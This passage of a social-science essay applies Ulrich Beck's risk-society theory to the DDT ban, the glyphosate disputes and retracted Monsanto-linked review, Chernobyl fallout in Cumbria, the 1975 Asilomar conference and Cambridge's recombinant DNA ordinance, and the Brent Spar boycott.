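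The companies appealed, and in December 1973 a federal court found "substantial evidence" for the ban. The decision was less momentous than it looks, because American use of DDT had already fallen from about 80 million pounds in 1959 to under 12 million, partly because insects had become resistant and better products had appeared. Only one firm still manufactured it. It was much easier for Ruckelshaus to ban a product in decline than one on which an industry depended. In 1974, EPA made an exception to the ban and allowed the Forest Service to spray DDT against a moth that was destroying fir trees in the Northwest. The ban also could not remove the DDT already in the soil and in people's bodies.

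### Symptoms, causes and new markets

Beck thinks industrial societies have nearly always treated the symptoms of a hazard, which opens new markets, instead of removing its cause (p. 175). Farming is one of his examples (p. 179). If farmers keep using chemicals, scientists have to develop stronger poisons, study their effects, set limits for them and test them on animals. Rotating crops to control weeds also requires research, but that research does not create the next problem.

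The main substitutes for DDT were organophosphates, a family of insecticides that interfere with nerve impulses. Ruckelshaus preferred them because they break down much sooner than DDT and do not travel as far. But they are far more poisonous to anyone who handles them carelessly, so part of the danger moved from fish and birds to farm workers. EPA and the Department of Agriculture therefore set up "Project Safeguard", a programme to teach people how to use the new products safely.

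Whether the ban treated only a symptom depends on what one considers the cause. The ban removed an insecticide that persisted for years and accumulated in animals, and bald eagles and peregrine falcons recovered over the following decades. It did not address farmers' reliance on poison, which is the cause Beck has in mind. However, he gives no rule for how far back along a chain of causes a remedy must reach to count as real.

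He also overstates the role of profit in the preference for chemicals. The 1963 panel thought officials had neglected the natural enemies of pests, and it wanted more work on them. But the Department of Agriculture had imported more than 500 insect-destroying species since 1888, and only about 36 had succeeded even partly. Predators usually leave enough of a pest alive to damage a crop, because they would starve if they killed all their prey. A farmer with one harvest a year therefore had reasons other than advertising to buy insecticide.

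Beck's claim that criticism becomes "the motor of expansion" (p. 161) has better support. Scientists answered each complaint about pesticides with a larger programme of research. The 1963 panel wanted long-term studies of toxicity, and EPA called better testing methods a priority. When Washington and Idaho got permission in 1973 to use DDT against a weevil, the conditions included research, and EPA provided for further tests of three possible replacements. By making safety data a condition of sale, governments created steady work for toxicologists in universities, companies and the consulting firms that serve both sides of lawsuits.

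Beck is suspicious of how science grows by studying its own mistakes. But this growth also produced the mouse study that counted against DDT, so it can supply evidence for removing the cause of a problem. Much depends on who pays for the new research and who controls the results.

### Glyphosate and the two agencies

Glyphosate is the active ingredient in Roundup, a weedkiller that Monsanto began selling in the 1970s. In March 2015, the World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". The agency found limited evidence in people, mainly from studies of a blood cancer called non-Hodgkin lymphoma, and sufficient evidence in laboratory animals. That November, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans.

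The difference between hazard (whether a substance can cause cancer at all) and risk (how likely it is to do so at the doses people encounter) explains only part of the conflict. IARC judges hazard and regulators are commonly said to judge risk, but EFSA's conclusion was about hazard too. The two bodies also used different evidence. IARC used only publicly available studies and included tests of weedkillers as sold, which contain other ingredients. EFSA assessed glyphosate by itself and had access to unpublished animal studies submitted by manufacturers. Where the evidence overlapped, IARC gave weight to tumours that became more frequent as the dose rose, whereas EFSA discounted several such trends because no single treated group differed clearly from the untreated animals.

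Each of these choices affected the result, and none was a plain error. They fit Beck's point on page 170 that scientists steer a conclusion by deciding what to include and how to interpret it. Each side in the later disputes could cite the verdict that suited it. Lawyers for people with lymphoma built their cases on IARC's classification, while Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, cites the regulators. The European Union renewed its approval of glyphosate in 2023 for ten years.

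The disagreement doesn't make the two verdicts equally justified. Regulators in the United States, Canada, Japan and Europe have sided with EFSA, and IARC is alone among the major bodies. The regulators' agreement counts for less because they rely on many of the same company studies, but they did at least read the studies themselves.

Courts have again helped in a limited way. In 2022, a US appeals court set aside the EPA's finding that glyphosate was not likely to cause cancer, because the agency had not followed its own guidelines for assessing the evidence. The judges applied the "substantial evidence" standard, which the DDT ban had met in 1973. They required the agency to show how its conclusion followed from the evidence it had reviewed, but did not decide whether glyphosate causes cancer. That requirement is a check on the free choice of findings that Beck worried about.

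### The review that Monsanto helped to write

In 2000, the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a review by the scientists Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, which concluded that Roundup posed no health risk to humans. In 2017, a lawsuit made internal Monsanto emails public. Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025) quotes one in which an employee suggested saving money on a new paper by "us doing the writing", with outside scientists to "edit & sign their names so to speak". The employee added that the company had handled the 2000 review the same way.

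Little happened for eight years. Alexander Kaurov, then in Wellington, and Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science at Harvard, found that the review was among the most cited 0.1 per cent of articles on glyphosate and that other authors kept citing it without mentioning the emails. In July 2025 they asked the journal to retract the review. Martin van den Berg, one of the journal's two chief editors, told Retraction Watch that this was the first complaint to reach him directly and that the journal could have acted in 2017.

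The retraction appeared that November. According to The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025), van den Berg cited concerns about the authors' "independence and accountability" and the integrity of the cancer studies they presented. He objected that Monsanto employees had apparently written parts of the review without being credited as authors, and that it had relied on unpublished Monsanto studies although other studies existed. Bayer replied that the acknowledgements had thanked Monsanto's scientists for their contributions. Williams's college had looked into the matter in 2017 and said it found no evidence that he had broken its rules.

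The strongest protest came in July 2026, when Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, called on the journal to reverse its decision. The 66 signatories, many of them senior toxicologists and journal editors, argue that van den Berg identified no scientific error. They say that the missing studies belonged to Monsanto's competitors, so Williams, Kroes and Munro could not have obtained them, and that the review disclosed this. Experts who later saw all the studies reached the same conclusion as the review. The signatories add that EFSA stated in 2017 that ghostwriting would not have changed its assessment.

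The retraction is not evidence that glyphosate causes cancer, and van den Berg did not claim that it was. But some of the later support is less independent than the signatories suggest. Williams was the lead author of the 2016 paper they cite for the findings of four "independent expert panels", and their reference list notes that it was corrected in 2018. Retraction Watch reports that three of Williams's glyphosate papers received long corrections that year because the authors had not fully disclosed Monsanto's involvement. Helmut Greim, the lead author of another supporting review, is among the signatories. Ten of the 66 signatories declared recent ties to glyphosate interests, such as employment, consulting or work in legal proceedings.

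The signatories make the same kind of accusation in return. They point out that the Rockefeller Family Fund paid for Kaurov and Oreskes's study, that neither author is a toxicologist, and that the retraction came days before the US government filed a brief supporting Bayer in court. By this stage, each side was discussing the other's funding as much as the evidence from mice. Beck had predicted something close to this, arguing that when experts contradict one another, personal credibility and access to the media influence who is believed (p. 169).

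His image of the sciences as "self-service shops" for wealthy customers (p. 173) is too mild for what the emails describe. Customers choose from what is already there, whereas Monsanto appears to have helped produce the argument and then present it under someone else's name. The sociologist Stephen Hilgartner, whose work *A reflexive look at reflexivity in environmental sociology* discusses, compares expert advice to theatre, where the audience sees independent and certain results while the doubts and bargaining stay backstage. This comparison fits the case better because the hidden authorship misled readers. Company data were no secret, since regulators require manufacturers to test their own products.

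The exposure began with patients who sued, not with scientists. A court case made the emails public, and only then could a historian and a colleague trace the review's influence. Beck lists the history and sociology of science among the disciplines through which science comes to doubt itself (p. 165). They played that role here, but only with documents that no researcher could have demanded. The correction remains incomplete. In the New Zealand Science Media Centre's *Glyphosate safety paper retracted after 25 years*, one of the people who requested the retraction says that a successor review from 2013, which *Le Monde* also reported to be ghostwritten, has not been retracted.

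In response to the lawsuits, Bayer announced in 2021 that it would replace glyphosate in its weedkillers for American home gardeners from 2023, a change regulators had not required. The company said it was doing so purely to limit litigation, not because of any doubt about safety. The replacements are other chemical weedkillers, and American farmers can still buy glyphosate.

### What the sheep farmers knew

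In all these disputes, experts fought other experts, and the British sociologist Brian Wynne thinks Beck gets this wrong. His 1996 essay *May the Sheep Safely Graze?* draws on a study of hill farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England. In May 1986, rain washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto their pastures. In June the government stopped them from moving or slaughtering their sheep, and officials expected the restrictions to last about three weeks.

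The scientists had based this forecast on clay soils, which bind caesium so that plants cannot take it up. In the acid, peaty soils of the Cumbrian fells, caesium stays available to the grass, so the sheep remained contaminated. The last restrictions in the area ended only in 2012. Officials also advised farmers to keep their flocks in the less contaminated valleys, although the farmers knew the valley grass would not last. When scientists fenced sheep into small plots to test a mineral that might absorb the caesium, farmers warned that animals used to open fells would lose condition in pens. The scientists later abandoned the experiment.

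Wynne concludes that lay people can have knowledge that experts lack, including exact knowledge of soil, grass and animals. He also concludes that Beck is mistaken to suppose that the public trusted science until experts began to disagree in front of it. Many of the farmers had long privately doubted official assurances, particularly about the nearby nuclear plant at Sellafield, which had a serious fire in 1957. They kept quiet because they depended on the authorities and on neighbours who worked at the plant, so an outsider could easily have taken their silence for trust.

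Beck gives lay people a smaller role. He calls their resistance to science "equally aggressive and impotent" (p. 160) until rival scientists take it up, and he says that protest depends on "counter-scientific" help (p. 162). He does think more and more people can judge scientific claims for themselves. *A reflexive look at reflexivity in environmental sociology* quotes later work in which he still wanted a public "armed" with scientific arguments. In his scheme, lay people supply pressure and judgement but rely on experts for the facts.

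Beck has the better case on the detection of hazards. No farmer could have found caesium in a lamb without a detector. Testing the farmers' suspicion of Sellafield also required laboratory work, and when scientists measured the caesium, they attributed roughly half of it to sources older than Chernobyl, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. Wynne is right about what comes after detection. Officials needed to know things about the fells that the farmers could have told them, both to forecast how long the contamination would last and to choose a remedy that a hill farm could carry out.

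Lay knowledge also played a larger part in the DDT story than Beck allows. Carson began *Silent Spring* after a friend in Massachusetts, Olga Huckins, wrote to her in 1958 about birds that had died in Huckins's garden after a plane sprayed it against mosquitoes. Many of the old eggs used to prove that shells had thinned came from amateur collectors, who had gathered and labelled them for decades without thinking of pesticides.

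## Geneticists who regulated themselves: the Asilomar conference of 1975

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. They usually put it into a bacterium, which copies the new DNA every time it divides and may also make the proteins it codes for. In 1974, biologists developing the technique asked colleagues everywhere to hold back from some of its uses, and in 1975 they wrote safety rules that a US government agency largely adopted. They did this although no accident had happened and no bestseller had alarmed the public, which fits poorly with Beck's expectation that scientists would take up the risks of their own work when public pressure forced them to.

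### Putting off their own experiments

In June 1971, Bob Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory telephoned the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg about Berg's plan to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that commonly lives in the human gut. SV40 could make hamster cells grow uncontrollably, and Pollack feared that it might cause cancer in people. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) relates that Berg dismissed the worry at first, then discussed it with colleagues and gave up the experiment a few months later.

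By 1974 other groups had put DNA from frogs and fruit flies into bacteria. Scientists at a 1973 conference had asked the National Academy of Sciences to consider the dangers, and Berg chaired the committee that took up the question. Its eleven members, several of whom were doing such experiments, published a letter in *Science* on 26 July 1974.

In their letter *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They asked only that scientists think carefully before using other animal DNA in this way. They acknowledged that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated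 risk", and called for an international meeting early the next year.

Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, which calls it the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science.

### Four days in California

The meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in Pacific Grove. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues) lists 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the press. The organisers mainly invited people who were working with recombinant DNA or considering it, and experts who could help judge the hazards. Nobody attended from the Boston chapter of Science for the People, a left-wing scientists' group. *Asilomar Goes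 Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) reports that the chapter sent an open letter arguing that such decisions "cannot be made without public participation".

Four of the conference's five subject areas were scientific, and the fifth covered "ethical and legal concerns". Issues in Science and Technology's *CRISPR Democracy*, a critical essay on the conference's legacy, therefore goes too far in saying that the agenda explicitly excluded ethics. But the session seems to have dealt mainly with liability. In the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), one of the four non-scientists who took part recalls that their job was to warn the scientists how severely society would punish them if an organism escaped and did harm. Inf'OGM (2025) quotes the molecular biologist Robert Sinsheimer, who complained in 1975 that nobody at Asilomar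 had explicitly considered the wider social or ethical implications.

The participants did not discuss biological weapons, which a recent treaty had apparently dealt with. Cobb (2025) points out in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that members of the Soviet delegation were involved in a secret weapons programme. The participants also set aside the deliberate release of engineered organisms, such as crops, because they felt unable to assess the risks.

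The remaining question was how to work safely in a laboratory. In *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) answered with the principle that containment should increase with the estimated risk. Physical containment means equipment and working habits that keep organisms in the room. Biological containment means using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, and vectors (the small DNA molecules or viruses that carry new genes into a cell) that cannot spread to other hosts.

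| Risk | Example | Physical containment | Biological containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no food or smoking, prompt disinfection | Ordinary bacteria and vectors |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | No pipetting by mouth, staff-only access, safety cabinets for work that produces aerosols | Existing vectors until safer ones are available |
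| Moderate | Putting DNA from mammals or birds into bacteria | Gloves, filtered vacuum lines, air pressure that draws air inwards | Bacteria and vectors that multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Making a more virulent human pathogen resistant to further drugs | Air locks, showers, treatment of all waste and exhaust air | Rigorously tested strains that grow only in the laboratory |

The statement deferred some experiments regardless, including work with genes from highly dangerous pathogens, work with toxin genes, and cultures of more than ten litres whose products might be harmful.

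The scheme helped people who disagreed about the danger agree on what to do. Someone who thought a risk was serious could ask for a higher level of containment without having to persuade everyone else to ban the work. Biological containment was especially useful for reaching agreement. Participants spent their free time in unscheduled workshops on how to build safer strains, and the organisers thought these workshops helped produce the nearly unanimous vote.

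That vote, by show of hands on the last day, approved most of the research under suitable safeguards. The levels were provisional, and Berg and colleagues admitted that estimates of risk would be "difficult and intuitive at first". The participants never discussed how anyone would check compliance. The organisers attached an outline for monitoring to their report, but not to the statement they published.

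The National Institutes of Health (NIH), a funding agency, supplied the missing authority. It set up an advisory committee, composed mostly of biomedical researchers, which turned the scheme into guidelines that the NIH director released on 23 June 1976. The guidelines ranked physical containment from P1, the least strict, to P4, and applied to any institution that received federal money for recombinant DNA work. They also influenced the biosafety levels that laboratories around the world still use, and AI companies later modelled their capability thresholds on those levels.

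### A board of residents

On the day NIH released its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on whether recombinant DNA research should take place in the city at all. Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory and had to hold a public meeting to get a building permit. In February it had advertised the meeting in the classified section of a local newspaper, describing the project as a renovation and not mentioning recombinant DNA, and few people came.

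Several Harvard biologists objected to the plan, and in June a cover story in the *Boston Phoenix* alerted the mayor, Alfred Vellucci. He had fought Harvard for years and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard to relieve the city's parking problems. But he asked sensible questions about why the university wanted to do the work in one of the most densely populated cities in the country, and what would go into the sewers. Scheffler argues that Vellucci's lasting contribution was to treat recombinant DNA as a matter of public health, over which American cities have broad powers.

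On 7 July, the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month halt to P3 and P4 experiments, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reports, and decided to set up a review board. The city manager, James Sullivan, was responsible for appointing its members, and City of Cambridge (1976) records his reasoning. He rejected a mix of supporters and opponents because they would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He also rejected a panel of scientists because the scientists were divided and few had an open mind. He chose residents, including a nurse, a structural engineer, a former mayor who was in business and an infectious disease doctor. The sociologist Sheldon Krimsky also served.

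The board could hire scientific advisers, ask for laboratory designs and obtain reports from the safety committees at Harvard and MIT. It worked as a kind of citizens' court, in which the universities had to show that the research was safe "beyond all reasonable doubt". Nobody could have met that standard in 1976, when even experts were guessing at the risks, and the board did not apply it literally. It recommended that P3 work go ahead with more safeguards than NIH required.

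When the board reported in January 1977, Vellucci wanted to extend the halt by another 90 days, but the council agreed to only 30, according to Dalton in *DNA, Eventually*. On 7 February the council voted 9 to 0 to turn the board's proposals into law.

The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines binding on all recombinant DNA research in the city, whoever funded it. It banned P4 work and required each institution's safety committee to include a community representative and laboratory technicians. Institutions had to monitor their workers' intestines for engineered bacteria and report unusual illnesses. A city committee could inspect laboratories, and a violation could lead to a fine of $200 a day or closure. The city committee also had to develop a way for staff to report violations directly to it. This was a modest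 version of the protection for insiders that Beck asked for nine years later.

Scientists were unhappy with this outcome. David Baltimore, one of the Asilomar organisers, complained to MIT's provost that the city forbade work that NIH allowed: "We need to be cloning now." Harvard's biologists had to borrow bench space elsewhere while the university's laboratory was under construction. Melvin Chalfen, the city's health commissioner, acknowledged that many of them felt handicapped, but he thought that if sufficiently safe organisms did not exist, the rules gave scientists a reason to create them.

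### Public spirit and self-interest

Many participants remember Asilomar with pride. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, described it as the start of an exceptional era for both science and public discussion of science policy. Defenders of self-regulation also like the flexibility of guidelines, which an agency can revise as knowledge improves, without the new vote that changing a statute requires. The guidelines loosened as experts came to regard the technique as safe, and engineered microbes now make insulin. But if the risks were always small, we can learn little from this good outcome about how well the safeguards would have dealt with a serious one. James Watson, who signed the 1974 letter, had decided by the time of the conference that there was no danger and that everyone should proceed with their experiments.

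Critics object to how the organisers defined the problem. *CRISPR Democracy* argues that scientists reduced a question about the future of society to the laboratory hazards they understood best, so that everyone else had to defer to them. Senator Edward Kennedy said at the time that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." On this view, the later disputes over genetically modified crops reopened questions that Asilomar had closed.

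There is good evidence that self-interest played a part. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg's later admission that the researchers feared a public debate would bring "crippling restrictions" on molecular biology. But Berg had favoured a narrow discussion before there was much threat of legislation. At a summer school in Sicily in 1971, young Europeans wanted to debate the ethics of genetic engineering, with Nazi Germany in mind, while Berg preferred to discuss health hazards. The story comes from a 1978 book by John Lear, in which Cobb has found factual errors. If the story is right, Berg's preference came at least partly from his habits as a biochemist, since he knew how to estimate an infection risk but had no comparable method for ethics.

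The Cambridge board further complicates the criticism, because its example suggests that a narrow agenda is not in itself a sign that scientists are protecting their territory. Its members had no grants to protect, and they said they did not share scientists' worries about lost funds or departing researchers. Yet they too set aside what they called the "philosophical issues" as beyond their remit and concentrated on safety. The residents differed from the scientists on enforcement and on who should sit on the safety committees.

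The conference's published statement warned of serious problems from large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture, and the ten-litre limit followed from that concern. This contradicts another claim in *CRISPR Democracy*, that nobody at Asilomar considered the difference between laboratory and industrial scale. The organisers noticed the issue but left it for later. By then companies wanted to use the technique, and the NIH guidelines did not bind them.

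The scientists handled the hazards in their own laboratories early and rather well. But the critics are right that neither this record nor their knowledge of plasmids gave them a special claim to settle other questions, such as what farmers should grow.

### The anniversary meeting of 2025

In February 2025 about 300 people met at Asilomar to discuss the future of biotechnology. The organisers invited artists, activists, social scientists and members of Indigenous groups, and a fifth of the participants were young researchers. Even so, GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) reports that campaigners and academics challenged the democratic legitimacy of anything the meeting might propose.

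The participants reached no joint conclusion about self-governance. Over the following three months they drafted 27 documents, which they called "entreaties", on subjects from biological weapons to artificial intelligence. Each needed the support of only 10 per cent of participants. Two entreaties on the use of biotechnology in conservation simply set out both sides of the argument.

Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) contrasts the promise scientists made in 1975, which NIH could turn into a rule, with the requests made in 2025. Participants at the later meeting asked others to act but promised nothing themselves, so regulators had no commitment to ratify. This is a fair description, but the difference is partly due to who was invited. The scientists of 1975 could promise restraint because they were the people doing the experiments. A meeting that includes everyone with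 a stake in a technology will contain many people, such as artists and campaigners, who have no experiments to give up and can only make requests.

Michael Imperiale, who helped lead the discussions on AI, told Michigan Public (2025) that in 1975 "a very tiny number of people" did this kind of work, so it could be kept more or less under control. He now thinks researchers alone should not decide. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* gives a recent example of how difficult control can be. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on genomes, left the sequences of viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Within a month of the model's publication, a user had put the data back and posted the altered model online.

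### When companies arrived

Scientists in 1975 had the advantage of small numbers. They also depended on public grants, so NIH could impose the same conditions on rival laboratories, and no one who complied had to fear that a competitor would ignore the rules. The pause was a fairly small sacrifice, since it lasted only months and covered only some experiments.

Commercial pressure was weak too, though not absent. A few weeks before the conference, Berg was horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had secretly sought a patent on a key technique. Cobb thinks that if this had come out in time, self-regulation would have looked like a way to get rich quickly.

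Private firms lack most of these advantages. A company that stops an experiment may lose its lead, and its investors expect a return. Congress never extended the NIH guidelines to companies, although commercial work soon made up at least 95 per cent of all use of recombinant DNA. Cetus put its laboratories in Emeryville, California, to avoid the rules it expected in Berkeley. When Emeryville passed its own rules, the company stayed and hoped nobody would enforce them.

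Firms in Massachusetts came to accept regulation because, according to Scheffler, they needed a place to work. Biogen, founded in 1978, wanted to be near Harvard and MIT. Cambridge had stricter rules than its neighbours, but the dispute there was settled, and a company could find out in advance what it had to do. The Genetics Institute tried Somerville, which had no rules, and faced 200 worried residents and a council that seemed ready to ban the work. It eventually moved to Cambridge as well.

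Biogen accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, but resisted an annual review of its permit because the city could then have closed a plant on which the company had spent millions. In April 1981 the council settled for a yearly inspection, with Vellucci casting the only vote against. Despite the law, a Biogen technician mistakenly poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink in June 1982.

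By then Cambridge needed the companies. The city had lost much of its manufacturing, and a state law of 1980 limited the property taxes it could collect from residents. No one came to oppose Biogen when it applied to expand in 1982. The head of the Genetics Institute later recalled that before a public hearing on the company's new site, Vellucci told him privately, "I'm going to roast you [...] but don't worry I want you here."

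## Boycotts and local votes: Brent Spar and AI data centres

Residents of Cambridge could put conditions on recombinant DNA research because their city council had legal power over the laboratories. People who object to a technology often have no such body to turn to, or live outside its jurisdiction. Beck thought they could still act through sub-politics from below, such as lawsuits, press coverage and boycotts. In 1995 a boycott stopped Shell from sinking an oil installation. In November 2026, Americans used local ballots to oppose data centres, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI models.

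### Courts, newspapers and citizens' groups

On pages 194 to 199, Beck argues that parliaments lost importance because democracy succeeded. In his summary, political modernization "disempowers and unbinds politics and politicizes society" (p. 194). People had won the rights to sue, publish and organise, and from the 1960s they used them far more than before. Someone who goes to court over a power station is using a right that a legislature granted, but the legislature plays no part in what follows.

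Beck thought West German judges had become more willing to use their independence. In disputes over reactors and pollution, the two sides' experts contradicted each other, so the judge had to choose between them. Lawsuits had become almost a normal stage in building a nuclear plant, and no ministry could predict how long they would take. Journalists had a different kind of power, because officials often ignored scientific studies they had commissioned until television or a popular newspaper reported them. People in government, Beck remarks on page 197, read *Der Spiegel*, not investigation reports. He acknowledged that the press depends on advertising, and that it can force a minister to respond but cannot make the minister's decision.

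Beck also counts private life as sub-politics, because couples' decisions about whether to have children affect pensions and the labour market. This stretches the term a long way, since hardly anyone has a child for political reasons.

In the 1990s Beck put more weight on direct action across borders. Mythen (2004), in *Ulrich Beck*, quotes his later definition of sub-politics as "direct" politics, in which individuals take part in particular decisions, bypass parties and parliaments, and often lack the protection of the law. Beck joked that people no longer had to sit through party meetings to be politically active and could do it "by heading straight to the disco". He expected "coalitions of opposites" that might unite governments, rebels and people of every class for a single purpose.

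Mythen tests the idea on genetically modified food. The British government supported the crops, while more than 50 organisations backed a five-year freeze and protesters wrecked test sites. Supermarkets then cut the number of modified products on their shelves, and Unilever rejected them. Shoppers thus got companies to restrict modified food after campaigners had failed to persuade ministers. But Mythen warns against building a theory on one case, because the British had particular reasons to distrust officials after several recent food scares, including BSE. He also points out that governments can use the language of personal responsibility to shift blame, for example by urging consumers to recycle while industry goes on polluting.

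### The sinking that Shell called off

The Brent Spar was a floating buoy in the North Sea in which Shell stored oil before loading it onto tankers. According to Erwood's *The Greenpeace Chronicles*, it was 147 metres high and could hold 50,000 tonnes of crude oil. When Shell no longer needed it, the company judged that taking it apart on land would be difficult and dangerous and cost more than twice as much as sinking it. Shell chose a site about 240 kilometres north-west of the Hebrides, in some 2,300 metres of water (Rice, *The beached buoy*, 1996), and the British government gave its permission.

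According to Greenpeace, its activists boarded the buoy on 30 April 1995 and occupied it for three weeks. They took samples from the storage tanks and called on drivers to boycott Shell's petrol stations, arguing that "the sea is not a dustbin." DW's *Brent Spar Revisited, 10 Years On* (2005) recalls that the boycott in Germany had support across party lines and that the chancellor, Helmut Kohl, opposed Shell's plan. On 20 June, Shell gave way and said it would dispose of the buoy on land.

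The British prime minister, John Major, had called disposal on land "incredible". He now called Shell's board "wimps", and the chairman of its British parent company wrote to apologise, according to The Independent's *Shell 'wimps' apologise to Major*. Major's government had given Shell a licence, and he had lent the company what Beck calls borrowed legitimacy. For a few weeks, however, German drivers were a greater threat to Shell than the government was, and the company abandoned the plan, leaving Major to defend it alone.

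Petrol is unusually easy to boycott because one company's fuel is much like another's, so a driver gives up almost nothing by going to the next station. This helps resolve a tension in *Risk Society* over whether public criticism works. Beck's more hopeful claim, that firms must justify themselves or lose customers, is more plausible where customers can easily identify the product and buy a substitute.

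The campaign was only partly a movement from below. The Independent attributed Shell's retreat to the German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, the boycott and Greenpeace together, and nobody can say what the boycott would have achieved alone. Kohl's objection to a British decision was fairly ordinary diplomacy. Beck's "coalitions of opposites" can include governments, but the more a coalition relies on them, the less it shows about consumer power.

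Greenpeace also got an important fact wrong when it claimed on 16 June that more than 5,500 tonnes of oil remained on board. Shell's figure, The Independent reported, was 100 tonnes of oily sludge, most of it inert silt. In September, Peter Melchett, the head of Greenpeace UK, apologised to Shell in a letter. Oil & Gas Journal's *Greenpeace: We erred in Brent spar controversy* quotes his explanation that sludge had blocked the vent pipes of two tanks, and that activists had mistakenly sampled the inlet of another tank instead of its contents. Melchett added that Greenpeace had often described its results as not definitive. Los Angeles Times' *Greenpeace Admits Error Against Shell* (1995) reports that the group still thought its goal had been right.

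Greenpeace published the mistaken estimate nearly seven weeks after the occupation began and only four days before Shell gave in. The estimate therefore did not start the campaign, though it may have hardened opinion in those last days. It certainly damaged Greenpeace afterwards, and Hacke (2023) quotes the political scientist Grant Jordan's verdict that the group hurt its own image more than Shell's.

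The campaign still had a lasting effect. In 1995 the OSPAR Commission, through which governments jointly protect the north-east Atlantic, called for a moratorium on sinking offshore installations, and a ban followed in 1998. Beck asks whether criticism changes the cause of a harm or only its symptoms. Brent Spar does fairly well by that test, because campaigners stopped one sinking and governments then prohibited the practice.

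### Motorists and ministers

The boycott was not necessarily more democratic than the decision it overturned. Ministers in an elected government had approved Shell's plan, and British voters could remove them, whereas nobody had elected Greenpeace. *Greenpeace and spar oil*, an editorial in the trade publication Oil & Gas Journal, complained that Shell had engineering experience, scientific studies and government permits on its side but lost to a group that claimed a higher moral authority.

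A petrol boycott also distributes power oddly, because people who drive a lot have more influence than people who drive little, and people without a car have none. Drivers who thought Shell was right had no comparable way to show it, since most of them had little use for extra petrol. A referendum on the Brent Spar would at least have counted votes from both sides.

Greenpeace was accountable to its donors. The Independent's *Better to blunder than to lie* argued that Greenpeace's supporters were tired of being manipulated by governments and business and would soon leave a group that did the same. The newspaper credited Greenpeace with admitting its mistake, and asked when anyone had last heard a government do so. But the workers who would have to dismantle a contaminated buoy on land had no special claim on Greenpeace's attention.

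The best argument for the boycott is that it gave some influence to people outside Britain who were affected. The sea does not belong to Britain alone, but only British voters could punish British ministers. Through a boycott, Germans who objected could put some pressure on a company that did business in their country. British voters had little direct say either, because a general election is a poor way to express a view on one oil buoy.

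Neither procedure gave the public good information. In *World at Risk*, a 2008 lecture, Beck asks who has the right to demand information about a risk, and from whom. He calls the rules that settle this "relations of definition". At Brent Spar, Greenpeace got its samples by occupying the installation without permission, and it took them incorrectly. Drivers heard one side say 100 tonnes and the other 5,500, and could not check either figure.

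Part of the dispute was about principle rather than figures. In *Greenpeace and Brent Spar*, a letter published two days after Shell's retreat, Gee (1995) pointed out that governments had now put the broad moral principle that nobody should dump waste at sea above the narrower test of the "best practicable environmental option", which compares the overall effects of the alternatives. He thought the campaign had been necessary but that environmentalists should accept the implications of putting the principle first. Chemists cannot measure whether the ocean is a proper place for waste, so the public has as good a claim to judge that as Shell's engineers. The principle can still lead to a worse result in a particular case. Rice, a marine biologist, argued a year later that sinking the buoy had been the right plan, though he thought Shell had chosen it for the wrong reasons.

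The boycott let more people influence the outcome than the licence had, but their power was unequal and the evidence they relied on was poor. The treaty ban was arguably more democratic than either, because several governments around the sea agreed to it and it applied to every company. The governments would probably not have acted so soon without the boycott. This suggests that sub-politics from below is better at forcing a question onto the agenda than at settling it.

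According to Holzer and Sørensen in *Politik i det refleksive moderne*, Beck saw the outlines of a global public in the Brent Spar case and was encouraged by its success. But he also called it a symbol of people's guilty conscience, which left them dependent on images staged in the media. Drivers could protest against the pollution of the sea and then fill their tanks with another company's petrol.

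### One word for boardrooms and boycotts

The sociologists Boris Holzer and Mads Sørensen call sub-politics a Janus-headed concept because it covers two different things. In passive sub-politics, people change society as a side effect of something else. Their example is the researchers who mapped the human genome to understand genes, with no political programme. In active sub-politics, people such as campaigners, ethical investors and boycotting consumers set out to change how others live. The side effects of passive sub-politics often give these campaigners something to protest about.

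This is roughly the distinction between sub-politics in firms and laboratories and sub-politics from below. It raises the question of why one word should cover both. A board that approves a factory and a driver who avoids a petrol station seem to share only that neither is a parliament, and a category defined by what its members are not will explain very little. Holzer and Sørensen make a similar objection to the German political scientist Michael Greven, who comes close to treating all decision-making as politics. They argue that if every decision is political, there is no reason to distinguish formal politics from anything else. They suggest that politics in the strict sense produces decisions that bind a whole group, which a lifestyle choice does not do.

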